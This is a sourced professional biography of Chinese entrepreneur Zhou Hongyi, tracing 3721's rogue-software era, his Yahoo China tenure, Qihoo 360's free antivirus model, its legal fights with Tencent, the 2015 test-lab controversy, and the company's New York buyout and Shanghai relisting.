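# Zhou Hongyi: a professional biography, from 3721 and Yahoo China to Qihoo 360, the CPPCC and AI

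## Education, 3721 and Yahoo China, 1988–2005

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎, born 1970) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who founded the address-bar service 3721, ran Yahoo's business in China, and then built Qihoo 360, the security company that made antivirus software free in China. He is chairman and general manager of the listed company, 360, and controls 52.45% of its votes, according to 三六零's April notice, *关于补选董事及董事会专门委员会委员的公告* (2026). 凤凰网's *周鸿祎提名，360迎来一位90后董秘* (2026), a news report of 1 December, still lists him as chairman.

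### Xi'an and Founder Group

Zhou comes from Qichun county in Hubei province. He entered Xi'an Jiaotong University by recommendation (保送), a route that lets strong pupils skip the national entrance examination. The trade newspaper 中国贸易报 (2012) reported that in his second year he came across a book about Silicon Valley's start-ups and their founders, and that it inspired him. The article paired him with Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and Zhou's public rival at the time, who had read a different book on the same subject at another university. The parallel seems a little neat, and the newspaper named no source for the story.

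According to China Vitae, an online directory of prominent people in China, Zhou took his first degree in 1992 and his master's in 1995. If the first degree took four years, he started in 1988. His master's was in systems engineering, from the university's School of Management. He then joined Founder Group (方正集团), a technology company that grew out of Peking University, and rose from programmer to project manager, department manager and general manager. *周鸿祎 Hongyi Zhou* (2011), a short official-style biography on the business news site 第一财经, lists him as general manager of a business unit, not of the whole group, and also as executive deputy director of the research and development centre.

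The date Zhou left Founder is less certain. According to China Vitae, he left in 1996 to develop his own internet product, but this contradicts the same entry's statement that he worked at Founder for several years after his 1995 degree. 滕 and 杨 (2012) give no departure date in *奇虎 360*, a teaching case from the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, which goes straight from his time at Founder to the start of 3721 in 1998.

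### A Chinese name in the address bar

Zhou founded 3721 in October 1998. The name comes from an idiom, 不管三七二十一, which plays on "three times seven is twenty-one" and means roughly "regardless of everything". He said his aim was to let Chinese people use the internet in their own language. Web addresses were then strings of Latin letters that many Chinese users found hard to remember, and search engines had barely begun in China. Baidu, later the market leader, was not founded until 2000.

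Firms paid 3721 a fee to register their Chinese names. Users who installed a small, free add-on for Internet Explorer, the browser that came with Windows, could then type a firm's name in Chinese characters into the address bar instead of a web address, and the add-on took them straight to the firm's site. All the service's income came from the firms, and IT World Canada described the business as the sale of internet keywords.

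3721 was more like a Yellow Pages directory than a search engine. It led users to firms that had registered, whereas a search engine looks through pages whose owners have paid nothing to be there. SCMP's *Yahoo! acquires HK software firm*, a newspaper report on the later sale, makes the directory comparison, while official biographies, among them Boao Forum's *ZHOU Hongyi周鸿祎* (2015), call 3721 a leading search engine with the largest market share in China.

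3721 still grew fast. By 11 January 2000, users had downloaded its software more than 1 million times, when China had about 8 million internet users. According to 滕 and 杨, 3721 became the first Chinese internet company to announce a profit in October 2001. In 2002 it made a profit of 40 million yuan on revenue of 140 million yuan ($16.9 million), according to China Daily's *Yahoo acquires leading 3721* (2003), and Zhou forecast revenue of 200 million yuan for 2003.

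The company also claimed that 90% of Chinese internet users used its service. Both China Daily and Berniker (2003), in *Yahoo's $120 Million Search Finds New Symbols*, attributed the figure to 3721. If the figure was based on browsers that had the add-on, it included people who had never knowingly chosen it, probably a good many by 2003.

### Rogue software

3721's success drew rivals, including the China Internet Network Information Centre (CNNIC), the semi-official body in charge of the country's domain names. CNNIC launched its own address-bar service and could draw on a rich database of firms that had already registered domains. Baidu launched a service that was free for firms, and Sina, Sohu and Tencent were also entering the market. By late 2003 Beijing 3721 was in several lawsuits with CNNIC and Baidu over real-name search and intellectual property.

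Only one add-on can act on what a user types into the address bar, so each company had a reason to get its add-on onto the user's machine first and keep it there. 滕 and 杨 describe what followed as a brawl in which the competing add-ons blocked and deleted one another, at the users' expense.

3721 partnered with many personal websites, which showed pop-up windows advertising its products, and some of those windows would not close. It also bundled its add-ons with free software and shareware. The installer offered a choice, but users who clicked through carelessly got 3721 too. Once installed, the software was designed to resist removal. Its Internet Assistant (上网助手), a companion tool for browser repairs and ad blocking, ran as several processes, and if a user shut one down, the others restarted it. The uninstaller sent users to a web page where the default choice was to keep the program. Files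 remained even after they completed that page and restarted the computer.

滕 and 杨 date the first of these methods to 3721's early promotion of its products, and describe them escalating as the market filled up. Competition made the company's conduct worse, but pressure from Baidu and CNNIC was not the only reason it began.

Programs that install themselves without clear consent and resist removal are known in Chinese as 流氓软件 (rogue software). In July 2005 an internet industry association published a list of ten such programs, with 3721's Internet Assistant at the top. Microsoft's anti-spyware program also classed it as spyware, so the complaint did not come only from Chinese competitors. The association relied mainly on companies to discipline themselves, which had little effect. A year later, a Chinese technology site published a count of at least 130 rogue programs.

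Zhou's critics called him the "father of rogue software". 中国贸易报 justified the title by saying that nobody could uninstall 3721's keyword add-on. 滕 and 杨 say, more cautiously, that an ordinary user would struggle to remove it completely. Neither account establishes that Zhou invented the methods, but 滕 and 杨 describe many companies later adopting them for profit and taking them further. The title fits in the looser sense that Zhou's product was the most prominent early example.

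Yahoo had owned 3721 for a year and a half when the list came out, but Zhou headed Yahoo China for most of that time, so the change of ownership is only a weak defence for him.

Zhou's answer, as 滕 and 杨 quote it, was partly an admission. He told them that he had made some mistakes, which he did not specify, and that he could acknowledge and correct them. He also said that rogue software was running wild in China, and that unless he did something about it, the bad name of having been "first" would stay with him whatever else he did. He was explaining why he had built 360 Safeguard, the free 2006 tool that removed rogue software, so the admission also served as the product's founding story.

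### The sale to Yahoo

Some sources date the sale of 3721 to 2003, when it was agreed, and others to 2004, when it was completed. Yahoo and 3721 announced a signed agreement on 21 November 2003. According to the press release attached to Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2003), Yahoo would pay "up to approximately" $120 million in cash over two years, subject to conditions. Yahoo completed the purchase on 2 January 2004, according to its *Form 8-K/A* (2004). The familiar figure of $120 million is therefore a maximum, and the filings do not give the sum Yahoo finally paid.

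Yahoo bought a Hong Kong company, 3721 Network Software, which owned the technology. A separate company, Beijing 3721, sold the keywords. Yahoo described the link between the two as technical cooperation, while China Daily reported that the Hong Kong firm controlled the Beijing one and that their boards had the same structure. Zhou was chief executive of the Hong Kong firm, and Yahoo announced no plans to change the management of either company.

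3721 appealed to Yahoo because of its revenue and customers. In the first seven months of 2003, Yahoo's Chinese portal took 13.6 million yuan in online advertising, against 168.49 million for Sina, the largest portal. 3721 had earned ten times Yahoo's figure in the previous year, mostly from the small and medium-sized businesses that Yahoo wanted to reach. Analysts disagreed about whether the purchase would work. Nathan Midler of the research firm International Data Corp called it good news for Yahoo. Michael Yin of the Shanghai firm iResearch thought Yahoo was anxious for a breakthrough and doubted that it could combine 3721's keywords with its portal.

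### Yahoo China and the exit

Zhou took over as head of Yahoo China in March 2004. 滕 and 杨 credit him with several reforms that year. During this period Yahoo launched Yisou, a separate Chinese search site whose name means "No. 1 search". ClickZ's *Yahoo! Launches Yisou* reported that the site used Yahoo's own search technology and opened only weeks after Google had invested in Baidu. Yisou was a different kind of service from the one Zhou had sold, because a user with a good search engine has less need of an address bar that recognizes company names.

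Accounts differ on how well Zhou did. According to 第一财经's biography, the Yahoo group's traffic in China overtook that of Google's Chinese search within a year of his arrival. The biography gives no figures, and it compares a group of sites, presumably including mail and news, with a single search service. Reuters' *Yahoo China and former exec in brewing legal battle* (2006) described 3721 as stumbling after the sale under competition from Google and Baidu, which was by then the market leader. 滕 and 杨 write that Zhou's attempt to change Yahoo China's strategy failed, but their source is an investment research note written for Qihoo 360's 2011 share offering, not anything from Yahoo.

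On 11 August 2005, Yahoo gave up running its own business in China. It handed its operations there to the e-commerce company Alibaba, along with $1 billion, in return for 40% of Alibaba's shares. China Daily (2005) listed 3721 among the assets transferred, with the portal, email, messaging and search. The deal also suggests that Yahoo had little confidence in what Zhou had built, but he was not solely responsible for the failure. Liu (2005), in *Yahoo's US$1b 'open sesame' for Alibaba*, described six years of frequent personnel changes and slow adaptation to the Chinese market, and Zhou had been in charge for less than a year and a half of that time.

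Accounts of his departure differ on both the date and the reason. 第一财经 and 中国贸易报 have his term simply running out in 2005, the latter in August, although 中国贸易报 also calls this the low point of his life. 滕 and 杨 have him leaving abruptly in July, before the Alibaba deal. Reuters, writing a year after the events, put his exit shortly after the deal's announcement. (The Boao Forum's biography has him leaving in 2004, which is a mistake.)

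If Zhou left in July, he cannot have left over a takeover announced in August unless he knew it was coming. A Qihoo spokeswoman told Reuters that he was free to pursue any business he liked from the end of 2005. That is almost exactly two years after Yahoo completed its purchase of 3721, and it matches the two-year payment schedule. Some obligation to Yahoo therefore probably did run for a fixed time, but it ended months after he left. A term of office from March 2004 to July or August 2005 would also have been an odd length. The official explanation that his term expired looks like a courtesy, and the business-school version looks closer to what happened, although its evidence is second-hand.

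In August 2006 Zhou sued Yahoo China, his former employer, for defamation in Beijing, and Alibaba, its new owner, announced that it would sue him in Hong Kong. Chinese media reported that Alibaba had accused him of unspecified "unethical business practices". Alibaba also said that none of its units would ever again invest alongside Zhou or deal with his companies.

In the second half of 2005 he joined the venture capital firm IDG as an investment partner. China Daily's *Zhou Hongyi* (2011) called him one of the most active investors of the time. His investments, some made after 2005, included the download tool Xunlei, the forum software Discuz! and the music service Kugou. If his obligation to Yahoo barred him from running a rival company until the end of the year, investing would have been a natural way to spend the wait. In March 2006 he and IDG invested in Qihoo, a search start-up that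 his former 3721 colleague Qi Xiangdong had founded in September 2005.

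## Free antivirus and the fight with Tencent, 2005–2014

Zhou came to Qihoo as an investor. Qi Xiangdong, a former vice-president of Yahoo China, had founded the company in 2005. In March 2006 Zhou, IDG and the venture capital firms Sequoia and CDH invested $20 million in it, and in August Zhou became chairman. The security business that made the company's name was nevertheless Zhou's project, according to 滕 and 杨, and he had started it before he became chairman.

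### From community search to 360 Safeguard

Qihoo began with community search, which supplied search functions to online forums and was meant to find the most relevant posts. The product failed. Zhou later said that forum posts were hard to index, that the idea came too early, before social networks and microblogs, and that the company never found a need strong enough to draw users. He also blamed a lack of focus, since Qihoo was running a question-and-answer site, a site that collected posts from elsewhere and a discount-coupon service at the same time. He thought the company could have succeeded with any one of them if it had persisted.

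After investing, Zhou put together a small team inside Qihoo to write a tool that removed rogue software, partly to repair the reputation 3721 had given him. The tool, 360 Safeguard, came out in July 2006. It was free and at first only removed rogue software. The established antivirus companies had avoided this work because it was technically easy, hard to charge for and likely to antagonize the firms whose programs they would delete. Later versions also cleared junk files, and by June 2007 the tool reached 28% of Chinese internet users a month.

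That June, Qihoo 360 added a function to remove trojans, programs that pose as harmless and then steal information or let an attacker in. Demand for the original tool was weakening because some makers of rogue software were giving up and others were turning to trojans and viruses. Zhou reasoned that a person with a few days' training could write a trojan, so new variants appeared constantly and many affected only a small group of people. Antivirus companies that released one version a year and updated it a few times could not keep up. 360 Safeguard soon had about 100 million users.

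### Going free

In mid-2008 the leading antivirus companies in China were Rising and Kingsoft, both Chinese, and Kaspersky, which is Russian. They relied on licence fees for income. A year of Rising's 2008 edition cost 80 yuan online. Zhou argued that security was becoming a basic service like search, chat or email, and should also be free.

Zhou had no antivirus program, so he first looked for a partner. Kaspersky agreed to distribute its software through 360 Safeguard, free for the first six months, after which Qihoo 360 sold licences as its agent. Zhou came to see this as reform rather than revolution. The price had fallen from 200 yuan to 30, but he thought many people would not pay even that. By his account, Kaspersky refused to make the product completely free and ended the partnership. 滕 and 杨's case does not include Kaspersky's version.

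The company's accounts complicate his story a little. Marbridge Daily's *Qihoo 360 to IPO on NYSE* (2011), a newsletter summary of the company's share prospectus, puts its 2009 sales of other firms' antivirus software at $16.3 million, about half its revenue that year. Qihoo 360 was still selling paid antivirus well after releasing its own free product. Committing fully to free antivirus did cost it money, as those sales fell to $3.9 million in 2010, but advertising revenue rose by twice the amount lost that year.

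Qihoo 360 hired engineers from older security companies, bought technology abroad and released 360 Antivirus in July 2008. At the end of the year, only about 1% of Chinese internet users used it, and that share was falling. Zhou concluded that the program was too big and heavy, like the products it was meant to replace. The team adjusted its protection levels so that it no longer seemed to slow the computer, cut the interface to three buttons and stopped alerts from popping up during games or presentations.

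The team also changed how the software detected malware. A traditional antivirus program kept a blacklist of known threats on the user's computer, so it missed a new trojan until the company had identified it and the user had downloaded an update. Qihoo 360 added a whitelist of programs it knew to be safe, which it said covered more than 99% of the operating systems and applications in common use. A file on neither list was probably new malware, so the software restricted what it could do while the company examined it.

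Qihoo 360 kept both lists on its servers, and users' computers checked files against them over the internet, a method called cloud scanning. Users no longer had to keep downloading updates, and each new user helped the company find new threats sooner. The company added cloud scanning to 360 Safeguard in September 2009. Interfax's *Qihoo launches first cloud security product in China* quoted Zhou's claim that it was nearly ten times faster than other antivirus software. By January 2011 the servers were handling more than 15 billion queries a day and taking in over 5 million new file samples.

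The permanently free version 1.0 of 360 Antivirus followed in October 2009. By December, 29.3% of Chinese internet users had it. The table gives monthly shares of internet users from the research firm iResearch, as 滕 and 杨 cite them.

| Product | June 2008 | January 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 Antivirus | not yet released | 63.5% | 82.2% |
| Rising | 37.6% | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| Kaspersky | 24.4% | 3.5% | – |
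| Kingsoft | 12.9% | 8.5% | 18.3% |

Rising and Kingsoft could match a free product only by giving up their main income. Kingsoft made its security products free in November 2010 and Rising in March 2011. 滕 and 杨 judge that this came too late to reverse the market trend. That is true of Rising, but Kingsoft's share more than doubled.

### How a free product earned money

The antivirus software earned almost nothing itself, but it brought in users and won their trust. Qihoo 360 then offered them a web browser, 360 Safe Browser, which it had first released in May 2008. Working with the small studio behind TheWorld, another Chinese browser, the company built it on top of Microsoft's Internet Explorer and added a way to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. Qihoo 360 again used security as its selling point, since people picked up many trojans by clicking on bad links.

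The browser opened by default on Qihoo 360's own start page, a directory of popular websites with a search box at the top, and the company made its money there. Google paid for each batch of searches that came through the box, up to an agreed limit. Other websites paid for a prominent link, and online games and shops shared what they earned from the visitors Qihoo 360 sent them. Zhou saw the browser as the company's turning point, because it changed Qihoo 360 from a maker of security products into a business that could direct traffic across the web.

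By January 2011 the browser had 172 million monthly users and the start page had 98 million. That November the start page overtook hao123, which had long been the leading Chinese web directory. The figures below come from Marbridge Daily's summary of the prospectus and the annual results in Qihoo 360 (2012).

| $ million | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 32.3 | 57.7 | 167.9 |
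| Online advertising | 13.9 | 38.8 | 123.0 |
| Advertising as share of revenue | 43% | 67% | 73% |
| Games and other internet services | 2.1 | 14.8 | 43.6 |
| Other firms' antivirus software | 16.3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Net profit | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Advertising here includes the search fees. Google supplied 21% of revenue in 2010 and about 10% in 2011.

In February 2012 Qihoo 360's products reached 94% of Chinese internet users, about as many as Tencent's or Baidu's, but its 2011 revenue was 1.05 billion yuan, against 14.5 billion for Baidu and 28.5 billion for Tencent. 滕 and 杨 attribute the gap to the indirect route from antivirus to advertisement, which lost some users at every step. Qihoo 360's users could also leave easily because, unlike users of a messaging service, they had no network of friends there.

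### The dispute with Tencent, 2010

Tencent ran QQ, China's most popular instant-messaging service. Zhou said that its business had barely overlapped with Qihoo 360's, and that Tencent turned against Qihoo 360 when it saw another company's software on as many computers as its own.

The friction began around the Spring Festival of 2010, when Tencent started bundling QQ Doctor, a security program much like 360 Safeguard, with its other software in smaller cities. Zhou's 3721 had once used much the same tactic. According to 滕 and 杨, QQ Doctor's reach passed 40% almost overnight, then dropped below 10% as users removed it. Their source for the drop is Baidu's online encyclopedia, so the figure is rough at best. On 21 September Tencent announced that it would automatically upgrade QQ Doctor to a new program, QQ Computer Housekeeper, which had all the main functions of 360 Safeguard.

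He answered within a week. On 26 September, Qihoo 360 published an article promoting its new Privacy Protector, which it said had detected "certain instant messaging software" looking through users' private files. The article did not name QQ, but Lehman, Lee & Xu (2010), a law firm, noted that one of its screenshots showed QQ's logo. Tencent replied that QQ was only running routine security checks. By 11 October, Tencent was accusing Qihoo 360 of a deliberate smear, and it then sued in Beijing.

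On 29 October Qihoo 360 released Koukou Bodyguard (扣扣保镖), a program that could block QQ's advertisements and switch off its extra services. Users downloaded it more than 20 million times in three days. Tencent gave QQ away and earned its money from those advertisements and extras, so the program threatened its income. Zhou said he aimed to find something users would like that he could do and Tencent could not, and to turn Tencent's strength into a burden.

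On 3 November Tencent told users that QQ would stop running on any computer with 360 software installed. It is unclear how many users Qihoo 360 lost as a result. 滕 and 杨 write that 60 million people removed its software, which would be about a fifth of the roughly 290 million monthly users it had that December. Charles River Associates' *Qihoo v. Tencent* (2017), an analysis by a consultancy that had helped Qihoo 360 in court, puts the loss at around 10% of users within 48 hours.

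The industry and police ministries stepped in on 4 November. Qihoo 360 withdrew Koukou Bodyguard, and by 10 November QQ ran alongside 360 software again. AFP's *China official lashes out at web firms feud* (2010) reported that the industry minister, Li Yizhong, called both companies "immoral" and "irresponsible". On 21 November the industry ministry ordered them to apologise publicly, and both did so that night. In January 2011 the ministry issued draft rules on competition between internet companies, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) read as a direct response to the dispute.

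Zhou and Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, both gave their side to the same newspaper reporter. Ma told Yang (2010), in *Exclusive Interview with the CEO of Tencent*, that he had faced an emergency. Koukou Bodyguard was gaining more than 10 million users a day, he said, and it asked people to back up their lists of friends, which he believed Qihoo 360 wanted for its own messaging service. He said he could not defend QQ by technical means, because 360 software worked at a deeper level of the computer than QQ, and deleting it without users' consent would have been illegal. He also said Zhou had earlier invited Tencent to buy a stake in Qihoo 360 and join an attack on Baidu, and had turned on Tencent when Ma refused.

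Zhou told Yang (2010), in *Exclusive Interview with the Chairman of Qihoo*, that the story about a messaging service was "a big lie". He said that a few programmers had written Koukou Bodyguard in less than a month, and that the company had never used anyone's conversations or friend lists. He half confirmed the talk of investment, saying that the idea had come up in conversation and that he had urged Ma to back start-ups and stop crushing them. Asked about an alliance against Baidu, he did not deny it, but talked about his own quarrels with Baidu.

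Ma conceded some of the facts behind the spying charge. He said that QQ had scanned users' computers since 2006 and uploaded suspicious material when it found a trojan, but never private information. Qihoo 360 was therefore right that QQ looked through files. Whether QQ spied on their contents was a separate question, and the first to reach a court.

### Three defeats in court

In April 2011 a Beijing district court ruled that the spying accusation did not fit the facts. The court ordered Qihoo 360 to pay 400,000 yuan, according to Caixin's *Qihoo Ruled Unfair Competition Against Tencent* (2011).

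Tencent brought its larger claim, over Koukou Bodyguard, in Guangdong in June 2011. It won 5 million yuan and a public apology, and the Supreme People's Court upheld the judgment on 18 February 2014. According to an English summary from WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency, the program automatically inspected QQ once installed and could report that 31 of 40 items had problems. It warned in red that QQ had a serious health problem and offered a one-click repair in green. The repair replaced QQ's own security screen with Koukou Bodyguard's, and users had to install 360 Safeguard before they could remove trojans.

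The judges reasoned that a free service paid for by advertising was a legitimate business, and that Qihoo 360 ran one itself. They held that Qihoo 360's real purpose was to promote 360 Safeguard to QQ's users by disparaging QQ. Qihoo 360 argued that it was innovating in the free spirit of the internet. The court replied that if technical progress excused any interference with another company's product, it would lead to a "law of the jungle".

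Qihoo 360 brought the third case itself, under the Anti-Monopoly Law. It argued that Tencent had abused a dominant position by forcing users to choose between QQ and 360 and by bundling security software with QQ. The Guangdong court dismissed the claim in March 2013. The Supreme People's Court upheld the dismissal in a judgment dated 8 October 2014 and announced on 16 October, but rejected much of the lower court's reasoning.

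Before a court can decide whether a company dominates a market, it usually has to define that market. Under the standard test, the court asks what customers would do if a monopolist raised its price by 5 to 10%. If many would switch to another product, that product belongs in the market too. QQ was free, so a 10% increase would leave its price at zero, while any charge at all would be an infinite increase and drive users to services quite unlike QQ. The lower court had used the price test and defined a market that was far too wide, covering social networks and microblogs worldwide. The Supreme People's Court preferred to ask what users would do if the quality fell. According to WIPO's *Beijing Qihoo Technology Co., Ltd. v. Tencent Technology (Shenzhen) Company Limited*, it defined the market as instant messaging on computers and phones in mainland China.

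Qihoo 360 lost even though Tencent had more than 85% of that market. The judges called market share a crude and potentially misleading guide in a field that changed so fast. They gave more weight to the number of new messaging services and to the 23 million users that MSN, a rival to QQ, gained in the month Tencent blocked 360. They held that the block had inconvenienced people but had not clearly shut out competition. The bundling claim also failed. In 2017 the court made the judgment a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow.

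Charles River Associates thought the evidence too weak for that conclusion. Tencent kept close to 90% of the market regardless of who entered it, and Qihoo 360's economist found no statistically significant change in Tencent's share, or its rivals', during the month of the block. A company looks powerful if it can make its product worse without losing users. The consultancy was hardly neutral, but it had a point about MSN. The court itself noted that many people used several messaging services, so those who added MSN had not necessarily left QQ. But the block lasted only days, which was too short to show whether users would have left for good.

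### Were users better off?

Users clearly benefited on price, because software that had cost 80 yuan a year became free and Qihoo 360's competitors had to follow. Coverage probably improved too. In mid-2008 all security programs together reached 67.5% of Chinese internet users, and by March 2012 360 Antivirus alone reached 82.2%. The company also had technical skill. 科技日报, a science newspaper, reported in July 2014 that Microsoft had credited it 41 times since 2009 for finding flaws in Microsoft's software, more than any other security company.

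It is harder to show that free antivirus made computers safer. Xinhua's *Virus infection expands on mobile terminals* (2011) cites an official survey in which the share of infected computers fell to 60% in 2010, the third straight annual fall. The decline began before the permanently free version came out, and the official who presented the survey credited better public knowledge and a shift by virus writers to narrower targets such as online banks.

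The free software also had drawbacks for users. They saw advertising on a start page that many had not chosen, even though Qihoo 360 offered to remove advertisements from QQ. Cloud scanning sent millions of file samples a day to Qihoo 360's servers while the company was accusing Tencent of prying into users' files. Qihoo 360 had a security reason for collecting the samples, but Tencent also cited security in its own defence. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* recalled complaints that 360 software was hard to uninstall and pressed users not to change browsers. Users had earlier made similar complaints about 3721.

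The most damaging evidence about quality came on 30 April 2015 from three independent testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain. Qihoo 360's product contained four detection engines, including one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender and its own engine, QVM. In a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, the laboratories said that every version Qihoo 360 submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and QVM off. As far as they could tell, the versions users received in its main markets had the opposite settings. Their test data indicated that this gave users considerably weaker protection and more false alarms. Users could change the settings, but most people never do. The laboratories withdrew all the certificates they had given the company that year.

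Qihoo 360 denied manipulation. It said that it had clearly declared the configuration, that its own engine suited the low-powered phones most of its users had, and that the tests reflected Western habits. The laboratories' account undercuts the first claim, since they said the company admitted the difference in engines only after several requests. Qihoo 360 also accused Baidu and Tencent of submitting special versions. The laboratories did find unexpected markers naming test labs in both companies' products, and similar ones in Qihoo 360's, but no sign that they gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage. (Tencent did later lose test rankings that year, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating*.)

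The company then withdrew from the three laboratories' tests. Less than a year earlier, 科技日报 had called its software the only Chinese product to hold a full set of international test certificates. The laboratories revoked only the 2015 certificates and did not say in their statement whether Qihoo 360 had earned earlier ones with the same settings.

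## New York, the buyout and Shanghai, 2011–2020

Qihoo 360 went public in New York while Tencent's first suit was still before a Beijing court. On 29 March 2011 it priced 12,110,800 American depositary shares (ADSs) at $14.50 each. ADSs are US-traded securities that represent a foreign company's shares, and two of Qihoo 360's ADSs represented three ordinary shares. They began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 March and closed that day at $34, more than double the offer price.

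Some sources put the proceeds of Qihoo 360's New York IPO at about $176 million and others at about $202 million. The lower figure covers only the American depositary shares (ADSs) in the original announcement by Qihoo 360 (2011). The company also gave its underwriters 30 days to buy up to 1,816,620 more, and they bought them all, which raised the total to 13.9 million ADSs and the proceeds to $201.9 million before fees. China Law & Practice's *Qihoo 360 launches its IPO in New York* (2011) uses the higher figure and calls the listing the largest by a Chinese company in the United States so far that year.

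In 2011 and 2012 short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, challenged Qihoo 360's figures. The best known, Citron Research, questioned its traffic and revenue. Qihoo 360 rejected the accusations and kept its listing. It reported revenue of $1.8 billion in 2015, more than ten times the 2011 figure.

### The buyout

In a going-private buyout, a small group buys all the publicly held shares and the company leaves the stock exchange. Investors later alleged that Zhou raised the idea with two investment funds and with Qi Xiangdong in May 2015, according to the US appeal ruling *Altimeo Asset Mgmt. v. Qihoo 360 Tech. Co. Ltd* (Menashi, 2021). On 17 June Zhou's group offered the board $77 in cash per ADS. *Chinese tech firm Qihoo gets $9B buyout offer from CEO* (2015), a news report from the next day, called it the biggest offer yet in that year's wave of proposals to take Chinese companies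 private. Share prices in China were surging at the time, and foreign shareholders were examining Chinese companies' finances more closely.

The board set up a special committee under one of its directors, Eric Chen, to assess the offer. The committee hired J.P. Morgan, which judged the price fair. The two sides signed an agreement on 18 December 2015 at a price 16.6% above the last close before the company announced the offer, and 32.7% above the average of the previous 30 trading days. Those premiums imply a last close of about $66 and an average of about $58, so the ADSs had risen sharply in the weeks before the offer.

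The deal was worth $9.3 billion, including about $1.6 billion to redeem the company's debt, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2015), the buyers' law firm. The buyers included Sequoia's China arm, an early backer, and the insurers Ping An, Taikang and Sunshine. AVCJ, a trade publication on private equity in Asia, counted 36 written commitments to invest. China Merchants Bank arranged a yuan loan worth $3 billion and a short-term bridge loan of up to $400 million.

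Zhou and Qi had agreed to vote all their shares for the deal, which gave it about 61% of the votes from the start. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Qihoo 360 Going Private at a Bargain Price?* (2015) doubted that the committee's approval made any difference, because the two men controlled 62% of the stock. The founders did control the vote, but the article confused votes with ownership. The whole buying group owned only 26.8% of the company and held 61.3% of the votes because the founders' class B shares carried extra votes.

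Shareholders approved the buyout at a meeting on 30 March 2016, with 99.8% of the votes cast in favour. The buyers then had difficulty moving so much money out of China and did not complete the purchase until 15 July. Qihoo 360 (2016) announced that holders would receive $77 per ADS, or $51.33 per ordinary share, and that trading in New York would stop that afternoon. Zhou and Qi, who were on the buying side, gave up certain shares without payment. Investors who had bought at the 2011 offer price and held until the buyout received more than five times what they had paid.

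### Into Shanghai through a lift maker

Qihoo 360 could have applied for an ordinary initial public offering in China, but companies waited in the queue for at least a year and a half on average. A backdoor listing, in which a company goes public by merging into one that is already listed, often took less than a year, but it was not certain to succeed either. In 2016 China's securities regulator had said it was studying how the return of overseas-listed companies affected the market, and Qihoo 360 had dismissed as rumours reports of a dispute with the regulator over the terms of a backdoor listing.

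After the buyout the company moved its main businesses into a new Chinese firm, 360 Technology. On 2 November 2017 SJEC, a lift maker listed in Shanghai, announced that it would take over 360 Technology. According to Yang's *Security Specialist Qihoo Finds Safety in Backdoor Listing*, SJEC would issue new shares to the 42 shareholders who had helped take Qihoo 360 private, in exchange for the company's assets, which the deal valued at 50.4 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). SJEC would sell its lift business to two of its controlling shareholders for 1.8 billion yuan, leaving the listed company with only Qihoo 360's business.

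Zhou would hold 12.14% of the shares in his own name. He had 23% when his holding companies' shares were included, according to Fortune's *This Tech Mogul Got $12 Billion Richer Just By Relocating His Company* (2018).

The buyers also had to repay the $3 billion they had borrowed from six banks, with repayment due to begin in December 2018, according to Dou (2017) in *360 Will Delay Repaying USD3 Billion Loans, Discloses Backdoor Listing Details*. In December 2017 SJEC announced that the first instalment would be postponed to June 2020, though the final date stayed at June 2023.

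The company began trading under its new name, 360 Security Technology, on 28 February 2018. The shares opened 3.8% higher, then fell by 10%, the most the exchange allowed in a day, and closed at 56.92 yuan. The company was still worth 385 billion yuan, or $62 billion, according to *Chinese internet security firm coming home from US valued at US$62bn*. That was more than seven times its value in the deal four months earlier.

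The gap came from SJEC's share price. The deal fixed how many new shares Qihoo 360's owners would get. After the announcement, investors bid up the existing SJEC shares, at one point by 550%. Anyone who wanted a stake in Qihoo 360 could get one early by buying the lift maker's shares.

At 56.92 yuan a share, a value of 385 billion yuan implies about 6.76 billion shares. The deal cut the stake of SJEC's controlling shareholders from 29.57% to 1.74%, a seventeenth of its previous size. If they kept the same number of shares, the old SJEC shares made up about 6% of the enlarged company, and the new shares, which the deal had priced at roughly 7.9 yuan each, made up the other 94%.

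| | Shares (billion) | Value at the deal price (billion yuan) | Value at the debut close (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares for Qihoo 360's owners | 6.37 | 50.4 | 362 |
| Old SJEC shares | 0.40 | 3 | 23 |
| Total | 6.76 | 54 | 385 |

Before the merger went through, only the old shares could trade. The $62 billion valuation of the whole company was therefore based on trading in about 6% of it, and 360's owners could hardly have sold all their shares at that price. Zhou's fortune, which Bloomberg estimated had risen from almost $2 billion to $13.6 billion, was a paper figure for the same reason. The shares fell about 8% more on the second day.

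The company's price had risen far more than its revenue, which grew from 9.4 billion yuan in 2015 to 9.9 billion in 2016. The debut price was about 39 times annual revenue, while the buyers had paid about five times. Profits have since remained low relative to the debut price. Eastmoney's *三六零：第三季度归母净利润1.08亿元 同比下降32.05%* (2026) reported that 360 earned 324 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.05 yuan a share.

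### Two explanations of the move

Zhou explained the move as a matter of national security. At the debut, he told Chinese media that the company's position as a Chinese internet security firm had been a sensitive issue in the United States and was one reason it left New York (Mo, *Qihoo 360's Shares Continue Plunge on Second Day After Backdoor Listing*). The previous November, he had said he wanted to align himself with China's national interest. On this argument, government bodies and other sensitive customers will not trust a foreign-owned company with their security.

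This argument has some merit, since the Chinese government was tightening its control over cybersecurity at the time. But most of the company's sales came from online advertising, which did not depend on such customers. The argument also explains why the company left New York better than why it listed in Shanghai, because the buyout had already removed the foreign public shareholders. Zhou had said he was in no hurry to relist, but a source close to the company told the Chinese news outlet Caixin that some of the buyout's backers were pressing him to do it.

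Critics saw a simpler motive, arguing that the buyers had paid a low price in New York and collected a much higher one at home. Qihoo 360 was one of about three dozen US-listed companies that announced plans to go private in this period, most of them in the first half of 2015, when China's stock markets were booming. The owners felt that American investors undervalued their companies. Sun Mengqi, an analyst at the investment firm BOCOM International, told Bloomberg that there could be "a substantial valuation gap" between the two countries.

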